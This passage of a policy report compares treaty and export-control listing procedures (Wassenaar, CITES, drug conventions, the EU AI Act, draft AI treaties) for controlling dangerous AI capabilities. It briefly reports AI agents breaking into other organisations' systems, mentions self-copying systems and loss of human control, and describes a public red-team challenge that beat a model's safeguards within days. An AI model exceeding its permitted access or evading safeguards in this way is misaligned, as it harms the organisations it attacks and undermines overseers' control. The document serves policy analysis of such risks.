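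This change took years. People had been suggesting alternatives since 1999, and by 2000 government and industry experts agreed that MTOPS was out of date. But a 1998 law used MTOPS in its reporting rules, and Commerce told GAO in 2002 that Congress would have to change the law before anyone could replace the measure. An AI treaty that named a particular benchmark in its articles could have the same problem. It would be better to put the benchmark in the schedule, or in a technical annex that members can revise even more easily.

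### The 2025 rule on model weights

A model's weights are the numbers that a developer sets during training. Anyone who has them and enough hardware can run the model without the developer's permission. A copy fits on ordinary storage devices and can be sent over the internet, so exports of weights are much harder to control than exports of a room-sized computer.

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security tried to control model weights by adding a new entry, 4E091, to the US control list. The entry covered the weights of closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations. According to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025), the rule took effect on 13 January and companies had to comply from 15 May. The bureau allowed the delay because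 the rule imposed new worldwide requirements on a fast-changing industry.

The rule did not cover openly published weights, and US export rules generally exempt published information. A company might therefore need a licence to send a closed model to one customer abroad but not to publish the same weights for everyone, even though publication is the most complete way to spread a capability. The exemption makes more sense under the Wassenaar criteria, because nobody can control the export of something that anyone can download.

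The bureau also tied the limit to published models. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains that the entry did not cover a closed model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced published model, so the limit would "float upwards" as developers released larger open models. If someone published a model trained with 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> would no longer need a licence. For computers, each such adjustment had required a presidential report to Congress.

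Automatic adjustment suits a technology that changes within months, but this version depended on training operations, which are only a rough guide to what a model can do. The closed model in the example might be far better than the published one at some dangerous task, and the rule would have removed controls on it anyway. Conversely, a small but well-designed open model could give everyone a dangerous ability without moving the limit, because its developer had used too few training operations. An AI schedule could avoid both errors by adjusting an entry only when a published model passes the test for the listed capability.

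On 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date, the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it. The department promised a replacement, but no new control on the weights of closed models appears to have followed by late 2026. The United States still restricts exports of advanced chips, which affects who can train and run large models. The White House Accord is voluntary and creates no licensing duty. Because the rule was never enforced, it is still unclear whether customs and export officials could have enforced a control on files.

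### How long closed models stay ahead

Whether a listed AI capability could stay under control depends heavily on how soon open models acquire it. Epoch AI, a research institute, measures this lag with an index that combines many benchmark scores. In October 2025 it put the average lag at three months. In May 2026 it reported that the lag had averaged four months since January, and that the gap in scores was about as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

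The lag is longer for some skills. In October 2026, Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry found that open models trailed by six to seven months on cyber capabilities, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, compares public benchmarks with private ones and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn Epoch's four months into seven or eight. The post also notes that some testers use hosting services that may run open models badly, which would exaggerate the gap.

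All these estimated lags are shorter than a treaty procedure. Suppose a closed model becomes the first to pass the test for live voice impersonation, the invented entry from the Stockholm comparison, and a state proposes a listing the same day. Under the timetable of the Chemical Weapons Convention, an uncontested entry would bind members about a year later. If open models took four months to catch up, the public would have had the capability for eight months by then. If they took eight months, the public would still have had it for four.

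The Wassenaar Arrangement would probably be no faster. Members change the lists once a year and then need time to put the changes into national law. The United States took about four months to put the December 2005 computer limit into effect, nine months for the December 2015 limit and nearly 15 months for the December 2021 limit.

A listing of the weights alone would then fail the US test of foreign availability. The quality would be comparable, because the open model would have passed the same test as the listed one, and the quantity would be unlimited. The source might also be outside the group. The strongest open model on Epoch's cyber index comes from Z.ai, a Chinese company, and China does not belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement.

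That last point depends on which states join. A lag of four or seven months partly reflects when a small number of companies choose to publish. A treaty that included both the United States and China could require their developers to test models for a listed capability before publishing them, and the lag might grow. This would be much harder than controlling exports, since it would also restrict publication at home. States would also have to agree on the requirement before the capability appeared, because it would not affect copies already in circulation.

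Some duties could still work after a model's weights are published. The largest open models need expensive hardware that few private people own, so most users rely on a company to run the model for them. Members could require those companies to check their customers or block certain uses. A determined group could still rent or assemble its own machines, as laboratories did with clusters in the 1990s. Checks on hosting companies might prevent much of the harm from voice fraud, which depends on many cheap calls. They would do less against a group that needed to use the system only once.

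A few months' delay can also be useful if others can use the time to prepare. For example, banks could change how they identify customers by telephone before a model that can impersonate those customers becomes widely available. This is a reason for a fast, temporary control, but only a weak reason for a permanent entry in the schedule.

### How items come off a list

The chemical treaties give little guidance on removing a chemical. The Chemical Weapons Convention has no test for removal, and its members have never removed one. The Stockholm Convention's Article 8 covers only adding chemicals, so a member that wanted to remove one would have to use the general rules for amending annexes, which set no criteria for removal. The convention tends to become stricter over time, because exemptions expire, and once no country is registered for an exemption, none can register for it again. Members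 must also consider every three years, with advice from WHO, whether countries still need DDT against malaria.

Leaving out rules for removal does less harm in a chemical treaty than it would in an AI treaty, because a molecule does not become less toxic. Knowledge about a substance and people's need for it can change, though, and the drug treaties provide for both. Under the 1971 convention, a state or WHO can request a drug's removal or transfer to another schedule by the same procedure used to list it. In December 2020, nearly 60 years after cannabis was listed under the 1961 convention, the Commission on Narcotic Drugs voted 27 to 25, with one abstention, to remove it from the strictest schedule while leaving it on another.

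CITES, the wildlife trade convention, has the most careful rules. Its members set them out in a resolution, Conf. 9.24, first adopted in 1994:

- A species cannot leave the convention straight from Appendix I, the strictest list. It must first move to Appendix II, and members must monitor the effect of trade for at least two intervals between their conferences, or roughly six years.
- A species should move down to Appendix II only if it no longer meets the criteria for Appendix I and a safeguard applies. For example, nobody may want to trade it, or the countries where it lives may have adequate management and enforcement, or the proposal may include an export quota.
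- A species should not leave Appendix II if removal would probably make it qualify for listing again in the near future.

In 1997 members moved the elephants of Botswana, Namibia and Zimbabwe to Appendix II on strict conditions, and in 1999 the three countries made a single trial sale of ivory to Japan. They and South Africa sold more in 2008. Researchers still disagree about whether the legal sales encouraged poaching, because monitoring can detect a rise in poaching after a sale but can't easily identify the cause.

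The last of the CITES rules addresses the possibility that a species is doing well because the listing protects it. An AI schedule would have the same problem, since a company may have no misuse to report because the schedule made it install safeguards. Reviewers would have to consider what would happen without the entry as well as what has happened under it.

The Wassenaar Arrangement removes items far more readily than any of these treaties does. The examples below come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's 2023 notice and its *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016).

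| Item removed | Meeting | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft seals and gaskets made from certain fluorinated rubbers | 2015 | Tests showed that they did not resist heat and chemicals as members had assumed |
| Plasma etching equipment for making chips | 2015 | Foreign availability |
| Underwater film cameras | 2015 | Digital cameras in separate housings had replaced them |
| Fluorinated silicone fluids | 2021 | Non-member countries had learned to produce them |
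| Technical data on four manufacturing processes | 2021 | Makers of golf clubs and cars now used them routinely |

Not all of these removals lasted. In October 2023 the United States put some advanced etching tools back on its own list to slow China's chip industry.

### Should removal be easy?

The strongest practical argument for easy removal is that outdated entries accumulate. The four manufacturing processes stayed on the Wassenaar list unchanged from 1996 until the 2021 meeting, although members revised the list every year. Until 2006, one US control started at 6 MTOPS, about the speed of an Intel 386 processor from the 1980s. When officials changed the measure, they converted this figure to 0.00001 weighted teraflops and kept it. Such entries waste exporters' and inspectors' time and make it harder to take the rest of the list seriously. Outdated entries could accumulate much faster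 on a list of AI capabilities, because an ability that is exceptional today may be routine within a year.

Easy removal may also make listing easier. A government that expects an entry to be permanent has more reason to fight it, or to demand exemptions in advance, as farming states did over chlorpyrifos. If it knows the parties will review the entry in two years, it may accept weaker evidence. Precautionary listings especially need such a review, because members adopt them before they know whether the danger is real.

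The main argument against easy removal is that some mistakes are permanent. If members wrongly keep an entry on voice impersonation, film studios pay for unnecessary paperwork, but if members wrongly remove it and a company publishes the weights, listing it again cannot bring the capability back under control. Testing may not prevent this mistake, because a test that fails to find an ability is weak evidence that the model lacks it. The companies that would gain from removal are also few, rich and well informed, while the people the entry protects may not know it exists. When the US raised its computer limits in 2002, for example, manufacturers had asked for the increase and supplied the forecast that justified it.

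Making removal harder does not ensure that anyone examines the evidence. The 1998 US law was meant to ensure this by requiring the president, before raising the computer limit, to report to Congress on foreign supply, all possible military uses of the newly released machines and the effect on national security. GAO found the reports inadequate in 2000 and 2002, and concluded the same about the new measure in *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006). The limits rose each time, because the law required a report but gave nobody the power to reject a bad one. An AI treaty would do better to require a finding from its review committee and to keep the old entry in force until the committee makes one.

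Under a sunset clause, an entry expires unless members renew it, so the burden falls on those who want to keep the control. If renewal needs consensus, as any change to the Wassenaar lists does, a single state can end the control by refusing. If renewal needs a two-thirds majority, just over a third of the members can end it. A periodic review is safer, because the entry stays unless members vote to change it, but they can neglect the review. A treaty could combine the two. An entry that members did not renew would drop to a reporting duty instead of disappearing. A developer with new evidence could also ask for an earlier review, much as it can under the EU's AI Act for a model that the European Commission has designated.

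The evidence required to remove an item should depend on the reason for removing it. If the claim is that a capability was never dangerous, the proposer should have to produce tests as thorough as those that supported the listing, because a mistaken removal could be irreversible. If the claim is that the capability is already public, the committee can check by running the entry's test on the published model, which might take days or weeks. But publication would justify lifting only the duties it has made pointless. Members could stop requiring companies to guard their weights but still require hosting companies to check who is using the system and for what.

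## How the European Union designates AI models with systemic risk

Open AI models can catch up with closed ones within months, so a listing that takes a year may come too late. The European Union avoids part of this delay by presuming that the largest models are risky and letting their developers argue otherwise. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, puts extra duties on developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", and the European Commission, the EU's executive, decides which models those are. This is the closest existing law comes to a listing procedure for AI, although the Commission classifies whole models rather than capabilities.

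A general-purpose model can do a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build it into their products. Systemic risk is risk that comes with the most capable models and could significantly affect the EU market, either because so many people use them or because they could harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. A model classified as having systemic risk is still allowed, but its provider, the company that puts it on the market, must test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against hackers. These duties apply even if the provider publishes the model's weights.

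### Two ways to classify a model

*Article 51* of the EU AI Act, as published by the European Commission, sets out two ways to classify a model as having systemic risk. The first covers models with "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the limit in the abandoned US rule on model weights. The second lets the Commission designate a model below this threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

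Whether a model meets the definition depends on how capable competing models are. A model could meet it in 2025 and fall short in 2027 without changing, because others had overtaken it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) acknowledge this and do not treat the definition as a fixed level. A definition that shifts like this would work poorly in a treaty schedule, because a model that can help someone culture a pathogen can still do so after better models appear.

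The fixed threshold partly makes up for this, since an overtaken model is still above 10<sup>25</sup>. But more models pass the threshold every year, and Epoch AI had already counted more than 30 by June 2025, a large number for a category meant for the most advanced models. The Commission has to change the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary, and it can do so by delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. The threshold was still 10<sup>25</sup> in the official text of July 2026.

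When the Commission had to decide which models count as general-purpose at all, it concluded that it was "not feasible to provide a precise list of capabilities". It settled instead on a computing threshold of 10<sup>23</sup> operations, together with the ability to generate language, images or video. It admits that this is an imperfect proxy and allows exceptions, such as a model that used 10<sup>24</sup> operations but can only transcribe speech. Listing capabilities would be easier for a treaty schedule, though still difficult, because the schedule would have to describe only the few capabilities that states want to control, whereas generality involves an open-ended set of tasks.

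When the Commission considers designating a model, it has to take account of seven criteria, which Prighter's *Annex XIII* reproduces:

- the number of parameters (mostly weights)
- the quality or size of the training data
- the computation used in training, or its estimated cost, duration or energy use
- the kinds of input and output, such as text or images
- results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including how autonomously the model works and which tools it can use
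- its reach in the EU market, which the annex presumes to be high once the model has 10,000 registered business users there
- the number of registered end users

Only the fifth criterion concerns what the model can do. According to the European Commission's *Recital 111*, designation rests on an "overall assessment", so no criterion has a fixed weight. The same is true of the guidelines of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Since a model can be designated for having an equivalent impact, the Commission could apparently designate a mediocre model because very many people use it. Counting users makes sense for a fault that affects every user a little, but it is a poor measure of the danger from a capability that one user could turn into a catastrophe.

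### What the provider has to show

Under *Article 52*, as the European Commission publishes it, a company planning a training run of 2.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will pass the limit. Companies reserve computing power in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the number of operations before the main run starts. It therefore learns about the model before anyone could test it. The notification gives the estimate to two significant figures and explains the method.

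The company may attach arguments that its model, "exceptionally" and because of its specific characteristics, does not present systemic risk. It can use benchmark results or forecasts to argue that the model will not match the most advanced ones. The Commission also advises it to describe the model's design, training data and expected tools. The argument has a better chance if the model is just above the limit, because the Commission considers how far the model exceeds it.

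Alternatively, the company can concede that the model is among the best but argue that it poses no systemic risk. This is much harder, because the Commission does not accept safeguards as grounds for that argument. It considers that a model with good filters still poses the risks the filters are meant to reduce. The company might have to show that its model excels only in harmless fields, which is true of few general-purpose models.

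The provider bears the burden of proof, and the standard is high. Its arguments must be "sufficiently substantiated" and "manifestly" call the presumption into question, so raising a doubt is not enough. Both phrases also appear in the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law that presumes a large online company to be a "gatekeeper" once it passes certain limits for size and users. Companies have occasionally rebutted that presumption. In September 2023 the Commission accepted that Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's browser did not qualify although they passed the limits. It rejected the arguments of ByteDance, TikTok's owner, and the EU's General Court upheld the rejection in July 2024.

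Before rejecting a provider's arguments, the Commission must send it a draft decision, hear its reply and let it see the file. The duties apply from the moment the model met the condition, including during this process, so a provider cannot delay them by submitting weak arguments. In the Stockholm procedure, by contrast, a chemical stays unregulated while the committee keeps asking for data.

If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when the provider receives the decision. The provider must notify again if the facts change substantially or if its information was wrong, and the Commission can then reverse the decision. This rule is sensible for AI because a company can give a model new tools or further training after the Commission has cleared it. The Commission treats everything the provider does to a model after the main training run starts as part of the same model's lifecycle.

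Below the limit, the burden is on the Commission. Except when a company heavily modifies another company's advanced model, only passing 10<sup>25</sup> operations currently triggers a notification. If a developer matched the best models with 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the Commission would have to discover this and make the case for designation itself.

| | Training above 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Training below 10<sup>25</sup> operations |
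|---|---|---|
| Who acts first | The provider notifies the Commission | The Commission, on its own initiative or after an expert alert |
| Who must produce evidence | The provider | The Commission |
| Outcome if there is too little evidence | The extra duties apply | The extra duties do not apply |
| When the duties start | When the model meets the condition | When the provider learns of the designation |
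| How the provider can challenge it | Arguments sent with the notification | A request for reassessment after six months |

A provider that fails to notify risks a fine, and the Commission can then designate the model without waiting for it.

### Alerts from the scientific panel

Since companies below the limit don't have to report themselves, the Commission needs other sources of information. One is a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, which advises the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these rules. According to *Alerts of systemic risks by the scientific panel*, the panel may send a "qualified alert" when it has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for classification. The panel must give reasons but not proof. Springlex's *Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) adds that at least a simple majority of the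 members must agree, or 31 if all 60 seats are filled.

After an alert, the Commission may demand information from the provider, test the model, or do nothing. The panel therefore has less power than the World Health Organization has under the 1971 drug convention. No alert appears to have become public by late 2026.

Other people can report a provider that breaks its duties, though such a report is not a proposal for designation. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes a complaints channel for companies that build on another company's model and an anonymous one for insiders such as engineers. The complaint form for the general public does not cover the duties of model providers.

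### How a provider can ask for reassessment

A provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months. The request must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. The Commission must take the request into account but may decline to reassess. If it reassesses and keeps the designation, the provider can ask again six months after that decision.

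Six months is short compared with the intervals of the wildlife convention CITES, but it is a long time for an AI model, which may be close to retirement by then. The rule also covers only models that the Commission has designated under the Annex XIII criteria. A model classified because it exceeded the computing threshold has no express right to reassessment, although it is just as likely to fall behind its competitors. Its provider would depend on the Commission raising the threshold, which would release every model below the new one, including any that remained dangerous.

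### Adding and removing high-risk uses

The Act also contains a conventional list, Annex III, of AI uses that count as high-risk. These fall into eight areas, including education, employment and policing. One example is software that ranks job applicants. An inspector can usually tell whether a product belongs on the list from what the seller says it is for, which is easier than finding out what a model can do.

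Article 7 lets the Commission add a use by delegated act if the use falls within one of the eight areas and its risk to health, safety or fundamental rights is at least as great as that of the uses already on the list. Because the test is comparative, the Commission does not have to define an absolute level of risk. The 1971 drug convention uses a similar comparison.

The Commission must also consider eleven factors, including how widely people use the system, whether those affected can avoid it, whether anyone can reverse the outcome, and whether other EU laws already deal with the risk. Past harm and benefits are also factors. Documented complaints to the authorities can be evidence of past harm. Unlike the Stockholm committee, the Commission weighs danger and usefulness together.

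Removing a use is harder, because the Commission has to find both that it no longer poses "any significant risks", judged by the same factors, and that deleting it would not reduce the overall protection under EU law. A use could become much safer than everything else on the list and still have to stay. Only the Commission can propose adding or removing a use, but the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member governments, can block the change within three months. Either body can extend that period by another three months.

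The Commission can't use the quick procedure to add a ninth area. The invented entry for live voice impersonation would fit none of the existing eight, so adding it would take a full amendment of the Act. This rule protects companies and governments from surprises, but it limits the quick procedure to dangers that the drafters roughly foresaw.

A provider can also decide that its product is harmless even though its use is on the list, for instance because the product only does a narrow preparatory task. The provider must record its reasons before selling the product, and authorities can ask to see them. The EU leaves this decision to thousands of small providers because no regulator could examine every case, but the Commission decides for the largest models.

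Nobody has yet tested the list in practice. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the duties for Annex III uses by 16 months, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. A main reason was that the technical standards were late, so companies would have had to comply without knowing what was required. An AI treaty could have the same problem if its members adopted an entry before agreeing on the test. The omnibus did not change Article 7 or the rules on classification, designation and expert alerts.

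It did extend the Act's list of banned practices. From 2 December 2026 the Act bans AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Lawmakers had to use the full legislative procedure because the Commission has no power to add a ban. The ban on selling applies to systems made for that purpose, and to systems that lack reasonable safeguards and foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material without major modification. Providers may still develop the underlying technical ability.

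This wording is closer to a capability entry than anything in the rules on systemic risk, and under it safeguards count in the provider's favour. It makes sense that they don't under the systemic-risk rules. The duties for systemic-risk models include having safeguards, so it would be circular to release a model from those duties for having them. A ban needs an exception for safe products, or it would cover nearly every image generator.

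### The first year of practice

The Commission could decide on classifications from August 2025, but it could not impose fines until 2 August 2026. In the meantime companies relied on a voluntary code of practice, drafted by independent experts and published in July 2025. Its safety chapter names four risks that signatories must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation. These four are the closest thing the EU has to a list of dangerous capabilities. Each company sets the capability levels at which it tightens its safeguards, so the levels for the same risk can differ between companies.

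Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories to the code. Meta declined to sign in 2025, and xAI accepted only the safety chapter. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act, and the Commission has warned that they may receive more requests for information. The omnibus removed the Commission's power to make a code generally valid throughout the EU, which had been one way to turn the four risks into a binding list.

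Two incidents in the summer of 2026 showed what the reporting duty is for. OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during security tests. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that, according to Commission officials, both companies had told them before the news became public. A review committee for an AI schedule would want this kind of evidence, and classification legally requires companies to supply it.

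The Commission first used its new powers a few weeks later. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. According to Mondaq, one set covered safety, security and independent testing, and another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Arab48 instead links the figure of 30 to the safety questions and reports that Chinese companies were among the recipients. The Commission has not named any recipients, and a request is not a finding of wrongdoing.

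As of late 2026, no provider seems to have publicly contested the presumption, and no designation decision seems to be public. The leading developers have little reason to contest it, since their models are almost certainly far above the threshold and the duties overlap with what they promised in the code. A small, efficient model, or one that newer models have overtaken, would be a better test of the rules, but the Commission has not yet had to rule publicly on either.

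### What a treaty could borrow

A treaty could copy the EU's presumption without its institutions. The entry for voice impersonation might presume that every speech model above a certain amount of training can impersonate voices, until the developer submits a result from the agreed test. The threshold could be crude, because the test would correct its errors. But a test with poor elicitation could miss the ability, so independent testers should run or at least repeat the test. The EU's rules accept a provider's own benchmark results, and the Commission has acknowledged that outside testers still use inconsistent methods.

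Notification would be harder under a treaty. The EU can put duties directly on companies, and one Commission decides for all 27 members. A treaty binds states, which would have to pass laws requiring developers to report to a national authority. A government might then withhold a notification about its own leading company. The treaty could reduce this problem by letting developers notify the secretariat directly and by allowing an expert panel to raise alerts that the review committee must answer within a fixed time.

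The EU can get answers from American and Chinese companies because they want to sell in Europe. It therefore has little influence over models that developers keep for their own use, including some of the most capable. A treaty could cover those models too, but only if the states where the developers are based joined, since members would control what happens on their territory.

The EU's high standard for rebuttal is tolerable partly because a company can challenge the decision in court. ByteDance lost its case, but the Commission had to defend its reasoning before judges. Without a court, a treaty would need a small appeals panel separate from the committee that made the decision. Companies should be able to appeal to it directly. If only states could appeal, as in the Stockholm Convention, a wrongly classified company would depend on its government to do so.

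A treaty could replace the EU's fines more easily than its court. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to withdraw a model. A treaty secretariat could do neither. But if a model is presumed to meet the criteria, it stays classified when its developer refuses to answer questions, so the committee doesn't need fines to get evidence from a company that wants its model declassified. It would need member states to enforce the duties that come with classification, because a company that can ignore those duties has no reason to seek declassification.

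## Draft AI treaties: what they would list and who could propose it

The EU presumes that a model is risky if its developer used a lot of computing power to train it, and most draft AI treaties also start from computing power. Researchers and campaigners wrote these drafts, and no government has adopted one. The drafters had to decide what to limit, what evidence could change the limit and who would judge that evidence, as would anyone writing an AI schedule.

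*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a ban on models trained above a fixed amount of computation. The most detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), has 15 articles with commentary. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US research group that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) would allow large training runs under outside inspection. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, proposes a broader plan in which states first agree on general aims and then add protocols on particular problems.

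| Draft | What it limits | What could change a limit | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | Bans models trained with over 10<sup>24</sup> operations; regulates those over 10<sup>21</sup> | More efficient training; to lift the ban, "compelling evidence" that human-level and superhuman AI can be safe | A yearly conference reviews the limits; a future agency adjusts them |
| Scher and colleagues | Bans training over 10<sup>24</sup> operations; requires approval over 10<sup>22</sup>; restricts some research | Tests of models trained within the limits; an urgent security risk | A technical body proposes; the United States and China can each veto |
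| Scholefield and colleagues | Requires audits of models above a computing threshold not yet set | Further research on how to measure computing power and what level is dangerous | National AI safety institutes |
| Cass-Beggs and colleagues | Sorts AI systems into four tiers of risk | For the prohibited tier, adequate safety measures | A political council, with a scientific commission to advise it |

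### How a computing limit would work

Under the MIRI draft, a developer planning a run of more than 10<sup>22</sup> operations would have to report its code and data and wait for written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site. To prevent secret runs, anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the hardware in a monitored facility. Sixteen of these chips would take about a week to perform 10<sup>22</sup> operations and about two years to reach the 10<sup>24</sup> operations at which the ban applies, which gives other governments time to notice.

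A fixed limit on training computation would become looser every year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a model trained at the limit in three years would match one trained today with 27 times as much computation. Miotti expects members to lower the limits as training becomes more efficient. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research that makes training more efficient, because otherwise governments would eventually have to monitor home computers.

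In the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed, regulation starts at thresholds ranging from 10<sup>21</sup> training operations (Miotti) to 10<sup>25</sup> (the campaign group PauseAI). Because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, Scher and colleagues chose a threshold slightly below what developers had used for some of the best models of mid-2025, and they describe their figures as guesses.

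### Whether any draft lists capabilities

None of the four drafts appears to contain true listing criteria for capabilities. Miotti's treaty bans human-level AI regardless of how it was trained, and defines it as AI that performs as well as people at "a wide variety of intellectual tasks". But it does not name the tasks or a test, so two governments could disagree about whether a particular model qualifies.

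Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No tester could safely confirm that a system has this ability, so their draft presumes that anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. The technical body could also pause a training run that showed "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", but the draft lets the body decide what is worrisome.

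MIRI's list of restricted research is the closest thing to a schedule in these drafts. It covers better methods for training general-purpose AI, methods for training outside monitored facilities, advances in making AI chips, and designs for more efficient chips. A research division would classify each activity as "controlled" (allowed but monitored) or "prohibited", and could change the categories later. The criterion is whether the research would "materially advance toward" superintelligence or make violations harder to detect. The word "materially" gives the division a lot of discretion. For example, the draft permits medical research only if it doesn't advance general abilities, but a cheaper training method developed for medical models could also make general models cheaper.

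Under the same draft, training runs above 10<sup>22</sup> operations could use only techniques on an approved list, which works the opposite way from a schedule. The Chemical Weapons Convention's inspection rules usually do not apply to a new compound until members list it, whereas a new training technique would be forbidden in large runs until the technical body approved it. An approved list is better protection against unforeseen techniques, but it would also block harmless improvements that the body had no time to examine.

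Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose tiers that resemble the schedules of the drug and chemical treaties. Low-risk AI would need no international rules, higher-risk AI would need a licence, very high-risk AI could exist only in a joint international laboratory, and states would prohibit extremely risky AI until there were adequate safeguards. Their outline clearly states the rules for each tier but includes no test for deciding which tier a system belongs in.

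The Global Call for AI Red Lines, signed by more than 200 public figures in September 2025, comes closer to naming capabilities. Its signatories want governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do or be allowed to do. The organisers' examples include giving AI control of nuclear weapons and building systems that can copy themselves without human authorisation. The nuclear example concerns a use of AI, so a state can promise to refrain from it without testing any model. A ban on self-copying systems would require a test, a pass mark and someone to run the test, all of which the call leaves to governments. The call urges governments to make a treaty but contains no procedure of its own.

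### Why most of the drafts control inputs

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do. They chose to limit computing power instead because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, whereas a developer can estimate how many operations the training will take. They also think that testing finished models would come too late, because once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who might train another.

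Computing power is also easier to police than software. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement notes that most AI chips pass through a few companies. Nvidia designs them, TSMC makes them, and TSMC depends on machines that only ASML produces. Inspectors can count chips and measure the electricity they use.

A numerical threshold also leaves less to argue about. Scher and colleagues cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons without having to agree on which warheads were too destructive.

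But a limit on training compute can miss dangerous capabilities. A speech model could probably pass the invented test for live voice impersonation after far fewer than 10<sup>24</sup> operations. A much larger model that only forecasts the weather would need an exemption. Developers can also improve results by letting a model compute for longer when it answers a question, which a limit on training does not cover.

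Scholefield and colleagues would use computing power only to select which models to examine. National AI safety institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, would examine every model above the threshold during its development, with access to its inner workings. Development of harmless models could then continue, however large they were. But such tests are still unreliable, and the British institute has stated that they cannot certify a system as safe.

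Much therefore depends on who bears the burden of proof, and this draft is inconsistent about it. The institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which puts the burden on the developer. But states have to pause development only if the institutes "determine" that the risk is unacceptable, which puts the burden on the institutes. If the tests were inconclusive, the developer could cite the second rule and its critics could cite the first, so a treaty would need to choose one.

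Scholefield and colleagues report an argument by the researcher Luca Righetti that a model that fails a dangerous capability test is probably safe, while one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. This is true of easy tests, such as exam questions. With a hard, realistic test, passing is stronger evidence of danger, and a model may fail only because the testers did not draw out its full abilities. An institute could use easy tests to clear harmless models quickly, but it would need hard ones to justify a pause.

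The argument for limiting capabilities directly is that it would target the danger itself. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, gives the examples of systems that can copy themselves or carry out cyber attacks at a certain level. But Finke prefers limits on computing power for now, because nobody has defined capability levels that a determined developer could not get around, and governments would disagree about which abilities are too valuable to restrict.

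A treaty could use both a computing threshold and a schedule. The threshold would determine which models the institutes must test, and the schedule would determine what they test for. The Scholefield draft already has the threshold and the institutes but no schedule, so each institute would decide for itself which abilities make a risk unacceptable. Small models would still fall below the threshold, so someone would need the right to draw attention to them.

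### What would lift a limit

Limits on computing restrict much harmless work, so their supporters need to explain when the limits would end. Finke examined earlier arms control and environmental agreements, including the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 and the Paris Agreement, and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. Most only set rules for how a dissatisfied member can leave.

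Finke grades possible conditions for relaxing a limit by several standards, including accuracy (whether the condition tracks the real risk) and verifiability (whether members can tell that it has been met). A fixed time limit scores high on verifiability and low on accuracy. Progress in safety research and in society's ability to cope scores high on accuracy but only medium on verifiability. A period without AI-related incidents is easy to check but is weak evidence, because it shows only that the permitted models are safe.

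Interested parties could also manipulate the conditions. Companies would try to meet the letter of a condition even if the danger had not fallen, and someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause incidents on purpose. One database that Finke cites lists 370 AI incidents in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors. A committee that counted incidents as evidence for listing a capability would have the same problem.

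Even an honest test of safeguards can mislead. Finke describes a test in which people spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system give harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. Evidence for relaxing a schedule entry should therefore include attempts by people whom the developer did not choose.

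Finke's plan would postpone the decision. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If members could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Members would know more by then, but a state that wanted the limits gone could refuse every proposal. Finke mentions that requiring agreement only from a chosen group of members might prevent this. The MIRI draft has no end date, and members could leave after 12 months' notice, compared with four months under Finke's plan.

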